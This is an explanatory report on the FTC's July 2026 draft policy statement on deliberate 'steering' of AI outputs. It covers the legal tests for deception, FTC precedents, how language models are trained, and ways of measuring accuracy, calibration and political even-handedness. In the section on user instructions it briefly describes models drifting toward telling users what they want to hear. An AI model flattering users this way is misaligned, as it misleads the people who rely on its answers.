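# Telling deliberate steering of AI outputs from error under the FTC's 2026 accuracy proposal

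## What did the FTC propose in July 2026?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that promotes competition and protects consumers. It protects consumers mainly through Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Section 5 names no particular industries, and the agency has used it against the sales methods of encyclopedia publishers and, in the last few years, against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do.

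On 1 July 2026 the FTC released a nine-page draft, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would apply Section 5 more broadly to AI. The proposed statement concerns companies that steer their systems, where steering means any design choice that moves a model's answers toward some objective. Developers do this all the time, and the FTC does not object to most of it. It objects when a company steers a model toward objectives that users neither set nor expect, and does not tell them. The typical case is a chatbot whose maker has trained it to slant its answers to factual questions for ideological reasons. In the agency's view, a chatbot that gets facts wrong because the technology is imperfect does not raise the same concern.

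Two chatbots could therefore give the same false answer, and only one of the companies behind them would be in trouble with the FTC, because of how its chatbot came to give that answer. Users cannot see the cause, and regulators (sometimes even the developers) may struggle to establish it.

### Origin and legal standing

The proposal goes back to two orders by President Trump. In July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies only to federal purchases and bars agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". He turned to the private market in Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025. It told the FTC to issue a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to AI models, and to explain how that ban overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models".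 The order gave Colorado's AI law as its example. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that both orders set accuracy against ideology and that the FTC has kept that framing.

In March 2026 the think tank TechFreedom asked the FTC to consult the public before issuing anything (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, *Comments of TechFreedom*, 2026). The commissioners voted 2–0 to request comment on a draft. In the announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (FTC, 2026). The draft appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July, and the comment period closed on 31 July.

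A policy statement sets out how an agency interprets a law and plans to enforce it, but it binds nobody. The law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), describes it as normally the least binding form of agency guidance and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's Office of Policy Planning, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that to create a binding duty, the agency would have to make a rule under Section 18 of the FTC Act, with advance notice, informal hearings and review by the courts. He adds that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes such as Section 5 for themselves and owe the agency's reading no deference. So if the FTC sued a company on this theory, it would still have to persuade a court that the company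 had deceived someone under existing law.

Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that a vague threat from a regulator can change what developers build even without a lawsuit, because a cautious company that can't tell what is prohibited will also avoid things that may be allowed. They regard this as a First Amendment problem and want the FTC to withdraw its draft.

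The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an entry in a regulation tracker, lists the agency as processing comments from 31 July. The Federal Register's record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still classed it as a proposal at the end of August. The wording may yet change, and several commenters asked for changes to the passages that matter most for this report.

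### The argument

Reduced to its steps, the FTC's reasoning runs like this:

1. AI companies represent, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim at the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers rely on this, and so they reasonably expect that a system does not secretly serve some other aim.
3. A company that steers its system toward an aim that users neither set nor expect, without telling them, acts against that expectation.
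4. The mismatch is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or buy.
5. Such a company is therefore likely to deceive its consumers, which Section 5 forbids.

The conclusion follows if you accept the rest of the argument. Most of the dispute is about what companies have promised and what consumers expect.

The FTC relies largely on advertising to establish the promise. It writes that companies have presented their products as aiming for "the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. It quotes xAI, which markets its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic, which describes its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", along with similar material from OpenAI. The FTC also relies on an implied claim, which is an unstated message that consumers reasonably take from advertising or a product. According to Inside Privacy (2026),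 a blog by the law firm Covington, companies sell these systems as tools for solving problems and providing information, and the agency thinks consumers reasonably infer that the tools are trying to do so.

Sayyed doubts that slogans can support this conclusion. "Like an expert in your pocket", another line the FTC quotes, is the kind of boast that advertising law usually treats as puffery, too vague for anyone to rely on. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make what seems a better objection, that companies compete by promising different things, such as "unfiltered answers" (xAI's phrase) or safety. It is not obvious how the FTC gets from such different promises to a single representation made by the whole industry. The objection is weaker against a case about one company, where the FTC could cite that company's own words.

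The alleged promise is about what an AI system aims at. The FTC acknowledges that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy". Any chatbot mistake would break a guarantee of accuracy, whatever the cause, but a company that promises only to aim at correct answers can keep that promise even if its chatbot is often wrong. Showing that the promise was false therefore requires showing what the system's designers were aiming at. The design objective is part of the alleged falsehood, even though the FTC holds that a company's motive for deceiving people is irrelevant.

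The FTC's earlier AI cases instead concerned claims about what a product could do. The agency acted against DoNotPay for advertising a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer, against Evolv over its claims about weapons screening, and against Workado over the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. One can check such claims by trying the product, but claims about a product's purpose are harder to check that way.

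The FTC's main evidence about consumers' expectations is a figure from a *Forbes* column about research by Anthropic: more than 90 percent of users do not check an AI system's answers any further. The FTC adds that people bring these systems medical, financial and relationship questions. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, reads the figure as a claim about the stakes, which is probably the most it can support, since a slanted answer can do more harm if people take it at face value. But, as Sayyed points out, relying on an answer is different from having a belief about how a developer trained the model. Someone who never checks a chatbot's answers might still assume that its maker had balanced accuracy against safety, legality and good manners. The FTC partly concedes this, writing that AI systems "are likely to simultaneously pursue multiple objectives" and that this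 will often match what consumers reasonably expect.

After that concession, the FTC can no longer say that every objective besides accuracy is suspect. It has to distinguish the objectives consumers expect from those they don't, and consumer surveys would be the natural evidence. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF found no surveys, studies of consumer understanding or complaint data in the draft. In practice, the FTC relies on a presumption instead. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, reads the draft as presuming that consumers expect accuracy unless a company has told them otherwise.

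The FTC describes steering as moving outputs "toward objectives other than those that consumers ask for or expect". According to Inside Privacy, this might include a developer altering answers to promote an ideology, appease political or public pressure, or avoid liability under a state law. The agency would not accept compliance with state law as an excuse, but it would accept a sufficiently prominent disclosure, because users who know of an objective can't say it was unexpected. Arnold & Porter warns that the risk would extend beyond big developers to companies that adapt someone else's model and offer it to their own customers, even if they have little control over how the underlying model behaves.

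The draft does not establish how often deliberate steering happens. It describes what a company "could be tempted" to do and names no company as a target. Sayyed traces the suggestion that developers are secretly training models to distort facts to a single news report about one employee's remarks, and recommends that the FTC use its power to demand information from companies before it finalizes anything. This is a fair criticism of the draft's evidence. It does not undermine the legal theory, since a rule against some kind of deception can make sense before anyone has committed it. But the agency has not yet shown, on even one real example, how it would recognize the conduct.

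### How a language model is made and run

The systems in question are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A developer makes one in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of writing. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right token slightly more probable next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant and may, for example, fail to stop writing.

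Post-training turns this text predictor into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also have people or other AI models judge which of two answers is better, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Its conversational habits come largely from this stage, as do many of its refusals. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF stress, nobody can do post-training without deciding what counts as better.

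After deployment, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but its answers still depend on the text it is given. The developer or the company deploying the model usually places a system prompt before the user's message, with standing instructions on matters such as role, tone and forbidden topics. Changing a sentence in this prompt can change the model's answers immediately, without retraining.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gave "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 8 percent. About one user in twelve would read that the capital is Sydney, while most of the others would read Canberra. The Sydney answer is a hallucination, a false statement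 that a model presents as fact. When answers to the same question differ from draw to draw in no consistent direction, the difference is random variation.

### Where the FTC draws the line

The proposed statement comes closest to setting a test when it describes a company that designs its system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". The law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), treats this phrase as the operative standard and calls it unworkable. Anyone applying it must be able to say that the output was worse, which requires some idea of what a better one would have been. They must also identify an objective other than the user's, which requires knowing what the user wanted, and show that somebody at the company intended the result.

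ZwillGen's main complaint is that the FTC assumes a model has a natural, undistorted state that developers then alter. The account of training above supports this complaint. A model fresh from pretraining reflects whatever people wrote, contradictions included, and developers' later work makes it more reliable about facts. ZwillGen says it is design choices "all the way down". If that is right, the FTC cannot identify wrongful steering by comparing a product with its unsteered version, because no such version exists. The agency might answer that it could instead compare the model a company sold with the one it would have built had it pursued only the aims its users expected. That comparison is coherent, but the second model is imaginary, and describing it requires knowing the aims and expectations that are in dispute.

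In footnote 46, the agency distinguishes steering from hallucination. False answers caused by technological limitations do not by themselves violate Section 5, although a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often its system hallucinates. The footnote does not excuse all AI errors. Ferguson said in September 2026 that businesses using AI agents (software that acts on its own on someone's behalf) cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

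Sayyed objects to most of the draft but calls the distinction in footnote 46 a sensible limiting principle. He wants the FTC to keep it and widen it so that it also protects safety training, refusals that follow a company's published policies, and the ordinary balancing of several objectives.

An error can result from both a technological limitation and a design choice. ZwillGen gives the example of a model that is uncertain about a fact. Its developer has to decide how readily it should guess rather than say it doesn't know, and users want both answers and accuracy. A developer who sets a low threshold for guessing knows in advance that the model will answer more questions but make more false statements. The extra errors seem to fit the description of a technological limitation, but the developer also seems to have intentionally accepted worse outputs in the service of another objective.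 The FTC would presumably excuse the developer because users expect a chatbot to try to be helpful, but that excuse depends on users' expectations rather than on the distinction between hallucination and design.

Some slanted answers don't fit clearly on either side of the footnote. A model may have an unintended skew, a consistent lean in one direction that its developer neither sought nor knew about. This skew can come from the people who judge answers during post-training. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who point out that even a representative panel of judges is likely to pass on the norms and biases of its own society and time. If the developer discovered the lean but tolerated it while pursuing something else, the lean is a known side effect. Deliberate steering, in the strict sense, is a lean that the developer set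 out to produce.

The FTC clearly intends its proposal to cover deliberate steering. Unintended skew should fall outside it, though "hallucination" is an odd word for such skew, since every statement in a slanted answer may be true. Known side effects are harder to classify. The company did not want the worse output for its own sake, but it shipped the product knowing what the product would do, and "intentionally" can be read to include or exclude that.

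In footnote 37, the FTC concedes that the exact line of what constitutes bias "may be difficult to draw", but says a developer crosses it by "forcing an AI system to prioritize a singular ideological objective over all else". Sayyed replies that a policy statement exists to give companies certainty and should not rest liability on a line its drafters say they cannot draw. Szóka and colleagues consider the footnote the core of the draft. They argue that the line is easy to see, because the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that it is not the government's job to correct what it considers bias in private expression.

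Sayyed's complaint may be a little too quick. Many workable legal standards are clear in central cases and uncertain in borderline ones, which courts resolve case by case. The footnote's bigger weakness is its central case, a chatbot that ranks one ideological aim above everything else, including correct arithmetic and working code. It is hard to think of a commercial chatbot that does this. The likely disputes concern a modest tilt on a few contested subjects in a product that otherwise does what its users ask, and the footnote gives no guidance on them.

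PPC Land likewise observes that the FTC does not define where routine safety tuning ends and prohibited steering begins. The agency could fix this with better drafting, but the problem of proving deliberate steering would remain. Arnold & Porter mention that generative systems may give different outputs to the same prompt, and expect companies to argue that this makes an accuracy standard even harder to apply.

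Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a minimum wage increase reduced employment, and the answer leaves out the best evidence on one side. The omission may be due to chance, in which case the next user will get the missing evidence. The pretraining text may have favoured one side. The people who compared answers during post-training may have preferred shorter ones, which led the model to drop the evidence. Or someone at the company may have written an instruction to leave such evidence out. The answer could be identical in all four cases, and the FTC has not yet described a procedure for telling them apart.

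## Does the law of deception depend on what a company intended?

A company can violate Section 5 without meaning to mislead anyone. But under the proposed statement, the FTC would have to prove something about purpose, because it accuses AI companies of making a false promise about what their systems are meant to do. The two points are consistent because they concern different kinds of intention.

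### The three elements

The FTC (1983) set out the test it still uses in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee that drew together decades of decisions. Deception has three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers in question are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material.

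A representation is an express or implied statement. An omission counts when a company leaves out information that people need to avoid being misled by its other statements or by their own reasonable expectations. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was deceived by the claim. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) acknowledge this in *Comments of Free Press*, though they criticize the draft on almost every other ground. It is enough that a practice misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

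The test for deception does not depend on the company's state of mind. In *FTC v. Bay Area Business Council* (2005), a telemarketing case, a federal appeals court held that the FTC need not prove intent to deceive. Sayyed cites that decision and the FTC's 1991 ruling against the food company Kraft for the rule that motive is irrelevant, which he considers well settled. In a common-law fraud case, by contrast, the plaintiff generally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant the victim to rely on it, as the research centre ICLE notes in its comments on the draft. Ignoring motive makes sense in a law that protects buyers, because a false statement harms them just as much when the company believes it.

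The FTC repeats the rule in its draft, giving profit and "shaping public opinion" as motives that make no difference. Szóka and colleagues think this goes too far, since courts look for an economic motive when deciding whether speech is commercial, and the FTC may police only commercial speech. But their objection is about which statements the FTC can regulate. If a statement is an advertisement, the agency doesn't have to ask whether the advertiser wanted money or votes.

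### When a claim is about purpose

"Intent" can mean at least three things here: the company's motive for steering its chatbot, such as conviction or fear of a regulator; any intent to mislead among the people who write its advertising; and what its engineers are trying to make the system do. Only this last meaning, the design purpose, is part of the FTC's case.

Suppose a marketing team writes, in good faith, that a chatbot always tries to give the most accurate answer it can. The team does not know that colleagues have trained the chatbot to play down research unfavourable to a certain policy. Nobody in marketing has lied, but the claim is false, and the company could be liable for it. To prove the claim false, the FTC would have to show what the colleagues were trying to do, but not why they wanted to do it.

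The FTC has long dealt with claims that are false because of what someone intended or believed, even though intent to deceive is not an element of the offence. In a bait-and-switch scheme, a shop advertises a cheap product it does not really want to sell, to bring people in and sell them something more expensive. The product may exist and the price may be correct, but the advertisement is deceptive because the offer is not genuine. In its Deception Statement, the FTC also mentions sales representatives who misrepresented the purpose of their first contact with customers (in a case against Encyclopaedia Britannica) and opinions that the speaker does not honestly hold.

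These precedents answer the charge of contradiction, but they are less useful for proving intent. A shop that runs a bait-and-switch scheme usually reveals its intent through its conduct. Its staff disparage the advertised product, refuse to show it or turn out not to have it in stock, and the FTC's guides on bait advertising list such behaviour as evidence that the offer was not genuine. A slanted answer from a chatbot contains no comparable evidence of intent.

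### Does the text support this reading?

Much of the draft's wording fits the view that the supposed promise is about a company's aims. The FTC says people have no reason to think that AI systems "aim to produce outputs" slanted by hidden ideological goals. It describes the harm as reliance on a technology that "by design, produces worse outputs". To stay out of trouble, it recommends that a company make truthful representations "about the aims of its model". It also accepts, in a passage quoted in IAPP's *A View from DC*, that a user might ask for something deliberately inaccurate, such as for entertainment, so the supposed promise cannot simply be that outputs are true. Footnote 46, which excuses hallucinations, would also be hard to explain if a false answer were enough to break the promise.

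Other passages fit less well. In its press release, the FTC (2026) refers to consumers' expectations of "objectivity and accuracy", and in footnote 37 it describes companies making "explicit and implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality". It also warns in the draft that people may pay for a service "that does not behave as advertised". A claim of neutrality can be a claim about behaviour. If a company advertises a chatbot as politically neutral and the chatbot consistently leans one way, the claim is false even if no one at the company intended or expected the lean. The FTC could then make its case by testing the chatbot's answers, without showing what the company intended.

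The draft therefore contains two theories, although the FTC does not separate them. The theory about aims takes up more of the text, and only it could plausibly cover the whole industry, since not every AI company advertises neutrality. But the theory about behaviour would be easier to prove against a company that had explicitly promised neutrality.

### Express claims, implied claims and surveys

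When a company makes an express claim, its words establish what it claimed, but implied claims require interpretation. The leading case on how the FTC may interpret them concerns advertisements for Kraft Singles. In the mid-1980s, Kraft advertised that it made each slice from five ounces of milk, and linked this to the calcium children need. The statement about milk was true, but processing removed about 30 percent of the milk's calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's. The FTC concluded that the advertisements falsely implied both that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that it had more than most imitations.

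Kraft argued that the FTC's commissioners could not know what consumers had understood without outside evidence such as a survey. Judge Flaum, writing for an appeals court in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), rejected this. He held that the FTC may rely on its own reading of an advertisement as long as the implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". Implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, an idea Flaum took from the FTC's decision in *Thompson Medical* (1984). That case concerned Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream whose advertising suggested that it contained aspirin. If the commissioners can't tell with confidence what an advertisement conveys, they turn to outside evidence, and the most convincing kind is a survey of people who have read the advertisement. They did so in *ECM BioFilms*, which another appeals court decided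 in 2017. The company sold an additive that was supposed to make plastic biodegradable, and the FTC used consumer surveys to show that people took "biodegradable" to mean that the plastic would break down within about five years.

Sayyed thinks the claim that an AI system serves no undisclosed objective is too far from the obvious end of this continuum for the FTC to infer it just by reading slogans. He would require evidence of what consumers understood from each statement by each company. He has a good argument, given the statements the FTC quotes.

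The FTC quotes OpenAI's statement that "we're working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable". In the original post, "Why Language Models Hallucinate", the next sentence describes hallucinations as a problem that remains stubbornly hard to solve. The Deception Statement requires the FTC to judge a communication as a whole, and a reader of the whole post would expect errors and learn little about whether OpenAI has other objectives. The FTC also quotes Anthropic's comparison of Claude to "a brilliant friend" who gives information "grounded in evidence", and its phrase "safe, accurate, and secure". The word "accurate" at least concerns the right subject, but it appears beside "safe", which suggests that Anthropic is pursuing more than one goal.

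xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" comes closest to what the FTC needs, because "truth-seeking" describes an aim and "unfiltered" seems to rule out interference. The likely defence is puffery, since the FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Szóka and colleagues say that nobody can meaningfully measure whether a chatbot is truth-seeking, and ICLE also classes the phrase as puffery.

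Critics of the FTC's theory are probably right that "truth-seeking" is too vague to test if it describes Grok's answers, but this is less clear if it describes what xAI is trying to build. If a company called its chatbot truth-seeking while training it to withhold well-established facts that embarrassed the owner, the description would be false, even without a scale for measuring truth-seeking. A slogan that is too vague to test as a claim about performance may still be definite enough to contradict as a claim about purpose, which makes the FTC's theory stronger than its critics allow.

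Courts may dismiss a company's statements of purpose as puffery. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a private false-advertising suit, an appeals court did so with YouTube's statements about its commitment to free speech. The FTC has also been cautious. In 2004 its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency could not have done so without evaluating the content of the news. A written order to slant the coverage would have given investigators something else to examine, but they would still have needed some idea of what unslanted coverage looks like.

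ICLE bases another argument on the major providers' terms of service, which warn that outputs may be wrong. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Grok's terms tell users not to rely on its outputs as the truth. ICLE doubts that broad slogans could outweigh such specific warnings. This is a strong reply to the claim that the companies guarantee accuracy, but a weak reply to the FTC's theory about aims, because a warning that a product makes mistakes gives users no reason to suspect that its maker intended some of them.

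### Materiality

The FTC argues that claims about an AI system's objectives are material because consumers use them to decide which system suits their purposes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026). The agency presumes that express claims are material because companies wouldn't pay to advertise things they think buyers will ignore. It also presumes this of claims about health, safety or a product's central characteristics. There may be no presumption for other implied claims, and a note in the Deception Statement calls for "special caution".

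Sayyed accuses the FTC of presuming materiality for an entire industry, even though its own guidance calls for caution about such presumptions. He grants that consumers may well care whether a system is built to answer their question or to advance a hidden agenda. But he wants the agency to prove that they do in each case, especially where the slant affects only some answers on contested topics.

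If the FTC did have to prove materiality, the standard might not be very demanding. Kraft produced a survey in which only 1.7 percent of respondents would have stopped buying Singles had they known about the lost calcium. The court still upheld the FTC's finding, citing, among other evidence, another survey in which 71 percent rated calcium as extremely or very important to their decision to buy. By analogy, the FTC might need to show only that users care about getting impartial answers, not that many would cancel their subscriptions over a particular slant.

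Intent matters here as evidence. If a company meant to convey an implied claim, the FTC presumes that the claim is material and that consumers who understood it that way were reasonable. It also presumes materiality if the company knew, or should have known, that a claim was false or that buyers would need information it had left out. In Kraft's case, internal documents showed that the company had designed its advertisements to suggest superiority over imitation slices. Kraft kept running them after warnings from a television network, its own advertising agency and a consumer group, and an executive argued against changing the text because sales were growing. Flaum found it reasonable to infer that Kraft thought the calcium claim was selling cheese. An email in which an AI company's staff worried that users would leave if they learned about a slant could be used the same way.

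### Substantiation and the earlier AI cases

The FTC can sometimes win without proving that a claim is false. Under the substantiation doctrine, a company that makes an objective claim about its product implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. If it has none, the advertising is deceptive even if the claim is true.

The case against DoNotPay, which marketed its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", worked largely this way. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. The agency therefore did not have to collect examples of bad legal advice. DoNotPay settled for $193,000.

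The FTC could check Workado's advertising against the measured accuracy of its product. The company claimed that its detector could identify AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy. Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* reports that the figure outside academic writing was about 53 percent, little better than a coin toss. The law firm adds that Workado had trained the underlying model mainly on academic texts, while presenting it as suitable for a much wider range of material. The FTC could establish all of this without asking whether anyone had intended the detector to fail on nonacademic writing.

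IntelliVision is perhaps the nearest precedent, because it involved a claim about bias. The company said that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for this claim. One can measure bias in such software as a difference in error rates between groups of people. The two sides of a dispute would less readily agree on how to measure political slant in a chatbot's answers.

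The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025. It alleged that the company sold small businesses a conversational AI that was supposed to replace human sales and customer service staff, and that it promised buyers large earnings, and refunds if they were dissatisfied. Testing those claims would mean trying the product and checking what buyers earned and whether dissatisfied buyers got refunds.

Rytr's case was different because the FTC did not accuse the company of misleading its own customers. Rytr offered a writing tool that could generate product reviews, and the agency alleged in 2024 that the reviews contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had entered. Comparing the input with the output could show this. The FTC argued that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented, arguing that the tool also had honest uses. In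 December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside, finding that the complaint did not make out a violation of Section 5. The 2024 majority had been willing to hold a developer responsible for what its tool could produce, regardless of the developer's aim. The July 2026 draft is closer to Ferguson's dissent because it considers design objectives.

The FTC could sometimes avoid proving purpose by requiring a company to substantiate its claims. If a company advertised its chatbot as politically even-handed, the agency could ask for the tests behind the claim and win if there were none. If a company claimed only to aim at accurate answers, it would have to produce records of how it trained the system. This would put the burden on the company, which has the documents, but only if the claim is objective enough to need evidence and is not mere puffery.

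Sayyed supports the substantiation doctrine and agrees with the FTC that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5 and that fine print cannot correct a prominent false impression. He proposes confining the agency's theory to verifiable claims, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. The FTC could usually prove such claims false without asking what anyone intended. But it would have to give up much of what it set out to police, since a chatbot can slant its answer to a political question without violating any constraint its maker has stated.

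### Knowledge and remedies

The company's state of mind matters more when the FTC asks for money. The ordinary remedy under Section 5 is an order to stop. For decades the agency also obtained refunds for consumers by going directly to court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that this section does not authorize them. That leaves mainly Section 19, which lets the agency seek redress from a company that has broken one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. There is no rule on steering AI outputs, so the FTC must first obtain a final order against the company and then convince a court that "a reasonable man would have known under the circumstances" that the practice "was dishonest or fraudulent".

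This standard is objective, so the FTC would not need an admission from the developer. But it would separate cases that look alike at the liability stage. A developer that secretly trained its chatbot to mislead users about a political question would probably meet the standard. An unintended skew would not, even if it made an advertisement false, because a reasonable person in the developer's position would not have known about it. A known side effect might or might not meet the standard, perhaps depending largely on whether the developer had hidden what it knew.

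Civil penalties under Section 5(m) depend on what the company knew. The FTC can seek them for breaking a rule if the company knew, or circumstances show that it must have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct. The FTC can also seek them for a practice it has already condemned in a litigated order, even one against another company, but only if the company actually knew the practice was unlawful. Neither a settlement with another company nor a policy statement counts as such an order, so the first company the FTC pursued for steering would not face civil penalties on this theory alone. If that company later broke the resulting order, the FTC could seek penalties under Section 5(l) without proving what the company knew.

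## What does "accurate" mean for a language model?

The FTC must define accuracy before it can show that a company aimed at something else. Sayyed complains that the draft leaves the word undefined, and the agency seems to mix several standards. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) summarizes the alleged promise as the "best, most accurate, and most faithful output possible". Steptoe reads the FTC as tying accuracy to the user's goal.

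People who build and test language models have at least six standards that could be called accuracy: whether a model's statements are true, whether its confidence is justified, how well its predictions match its training text, whether its answer sticks to a source the user supplied, whether it does what the user asked, and whether it treats opposing sides alike.

### True statements and justified confidence

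Factual correctness is the most familiar standard. A tester asks a model questions with known answers and counts how many it gets right. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses difficult questions on subjects such as business, health, law, science and software. On the version the company introduced in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, at 68 percent. The company had just removed the questions that had become too easy, so this score does not mean that good chatbots get a third of everyday questions wrong.

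A model can also decline to answer, so Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 percent. A low rate can reflect caution more than knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score zero. Before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 1 percent.

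The company's main score adds correct answers, subtracts wrong ones and leaves out refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Combined with the other published figures, these scores imply that out of 100 questions Claude answered 68 correctly and about 22 wrongly, while Gemini answered about 59 correctly and only 5 wrongly. Either could be called the more accurate model. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Claude, but Gemini would be safer for someone who can't. These figures quantify the trade-off ZwillGen describes between answering and admitting uncertainty. The trade-off remains even though models have improved considerably since the benchmark launched in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero.

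Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, and 45 of them are correct. It gives the other 40 with 60 percent confidence, and 24 of them are correct. The model is well calibrated at 60 percent confidence, because 24 out of 40 is 60 percent. At 90 percent confidence, it is right only 75 percent of the time, so it is overconfident by 15 points. Testers often average such gaps, weighted by the number of answers, into an expected calibration error, which here is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points.

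A model can be perfectly calibrated and still do no better than chance. If it assigns 50 percent confidence to every answer to a yes-or-no question, and half its answers are right, its calibration error is zero. Calibration still matters to the FTC's proposal, because a developer could slant a chatbot without making it state anything false about the world. The developer could train it to express confidence in findings that favour one side and doubt about equally good findings that favour the other.

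### Training text, supplied sources and instructions

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, citing a 2025 article by the linguist Philip Resnik, say that in the strictest technical sense a language model is accurate when it matches the probability distribution of the language it was trained on. Developers measure this on text the model was not trained on. They take the probability p that the model gave to each actual next token and average −ln p over all the tokens. This average is called the loss, and lower is better.

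The model that gave "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 8 percent as the capital of Australia has a loss on that token of about 0.11 if the passage continues with "Canberra" and about 2.5 if it continues with "Sydney", a common mistake. If 8 percent of writers make that mistake, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving "Sydney" exactly 8 percent. Training the model to always say "Canberra" makes it a better source of facts, but it then predicts the text less well.

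Consumers probably don't have this kind of accuracy in mind when they use a chatbot. The FTC describes AI models as working to "distill all of human knowledge", which sounds more like a promise of facts. But as the three groups point out, a body of text captures only part of how people use language, and learning to imitate that text does not by itself teach a model which parts are true.

Faithfulness to a source is easier to connect with what users want. A tester gives the model a document, asks for a summary and looks for statements that the document does not support. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites July 2026 figures from the company Vectara, which found hallucinations in 7 percent of cases for GPT 5.4 and 3.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither is among today's leading models. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis built with the company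 Harvey, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Faithfulness does not guarantee truth, because a faithful summary of a mistaken report repeats the mistake.

Testers can also check whether a model followed instructions. The IFBench benchmark does this with 58 kinds of verifiable requirement. This approach suits instructions such as word limits. But a user's objective is usually broader than the literal request, and it varies with the product. The app industry group ACT objects that "best output" is not a uniform standard, because a creative-writing tool and an assistant for children should respond differently.

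The user's wishes can even conflict with the facts. ZwillGen notes that models drift toward telling users what they want to hear, because users prefer validation. Training a model to resist this could count as overriding the user's objective or as preventing an inaccuracy. The FTC could reasonably reply that people who ask a factual question want the truth, whatever they enjoy hearing, but the agency would then have to infer the user's objective.

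### Even-handedness

Contested political questions have no agreed correct answer, so testers compare how a model treats the two sides. In a matched-pair test, they give it two prompts that differ only in political or group content and compare the answers. Developers also grade individual answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes scoring answers on five kinds of bias, including language that dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms. OpenAI took topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural disputes, and wrote reference answers to guide the grading. The method is practical, but OpenAI is grading its model against its own idea of objectivity.

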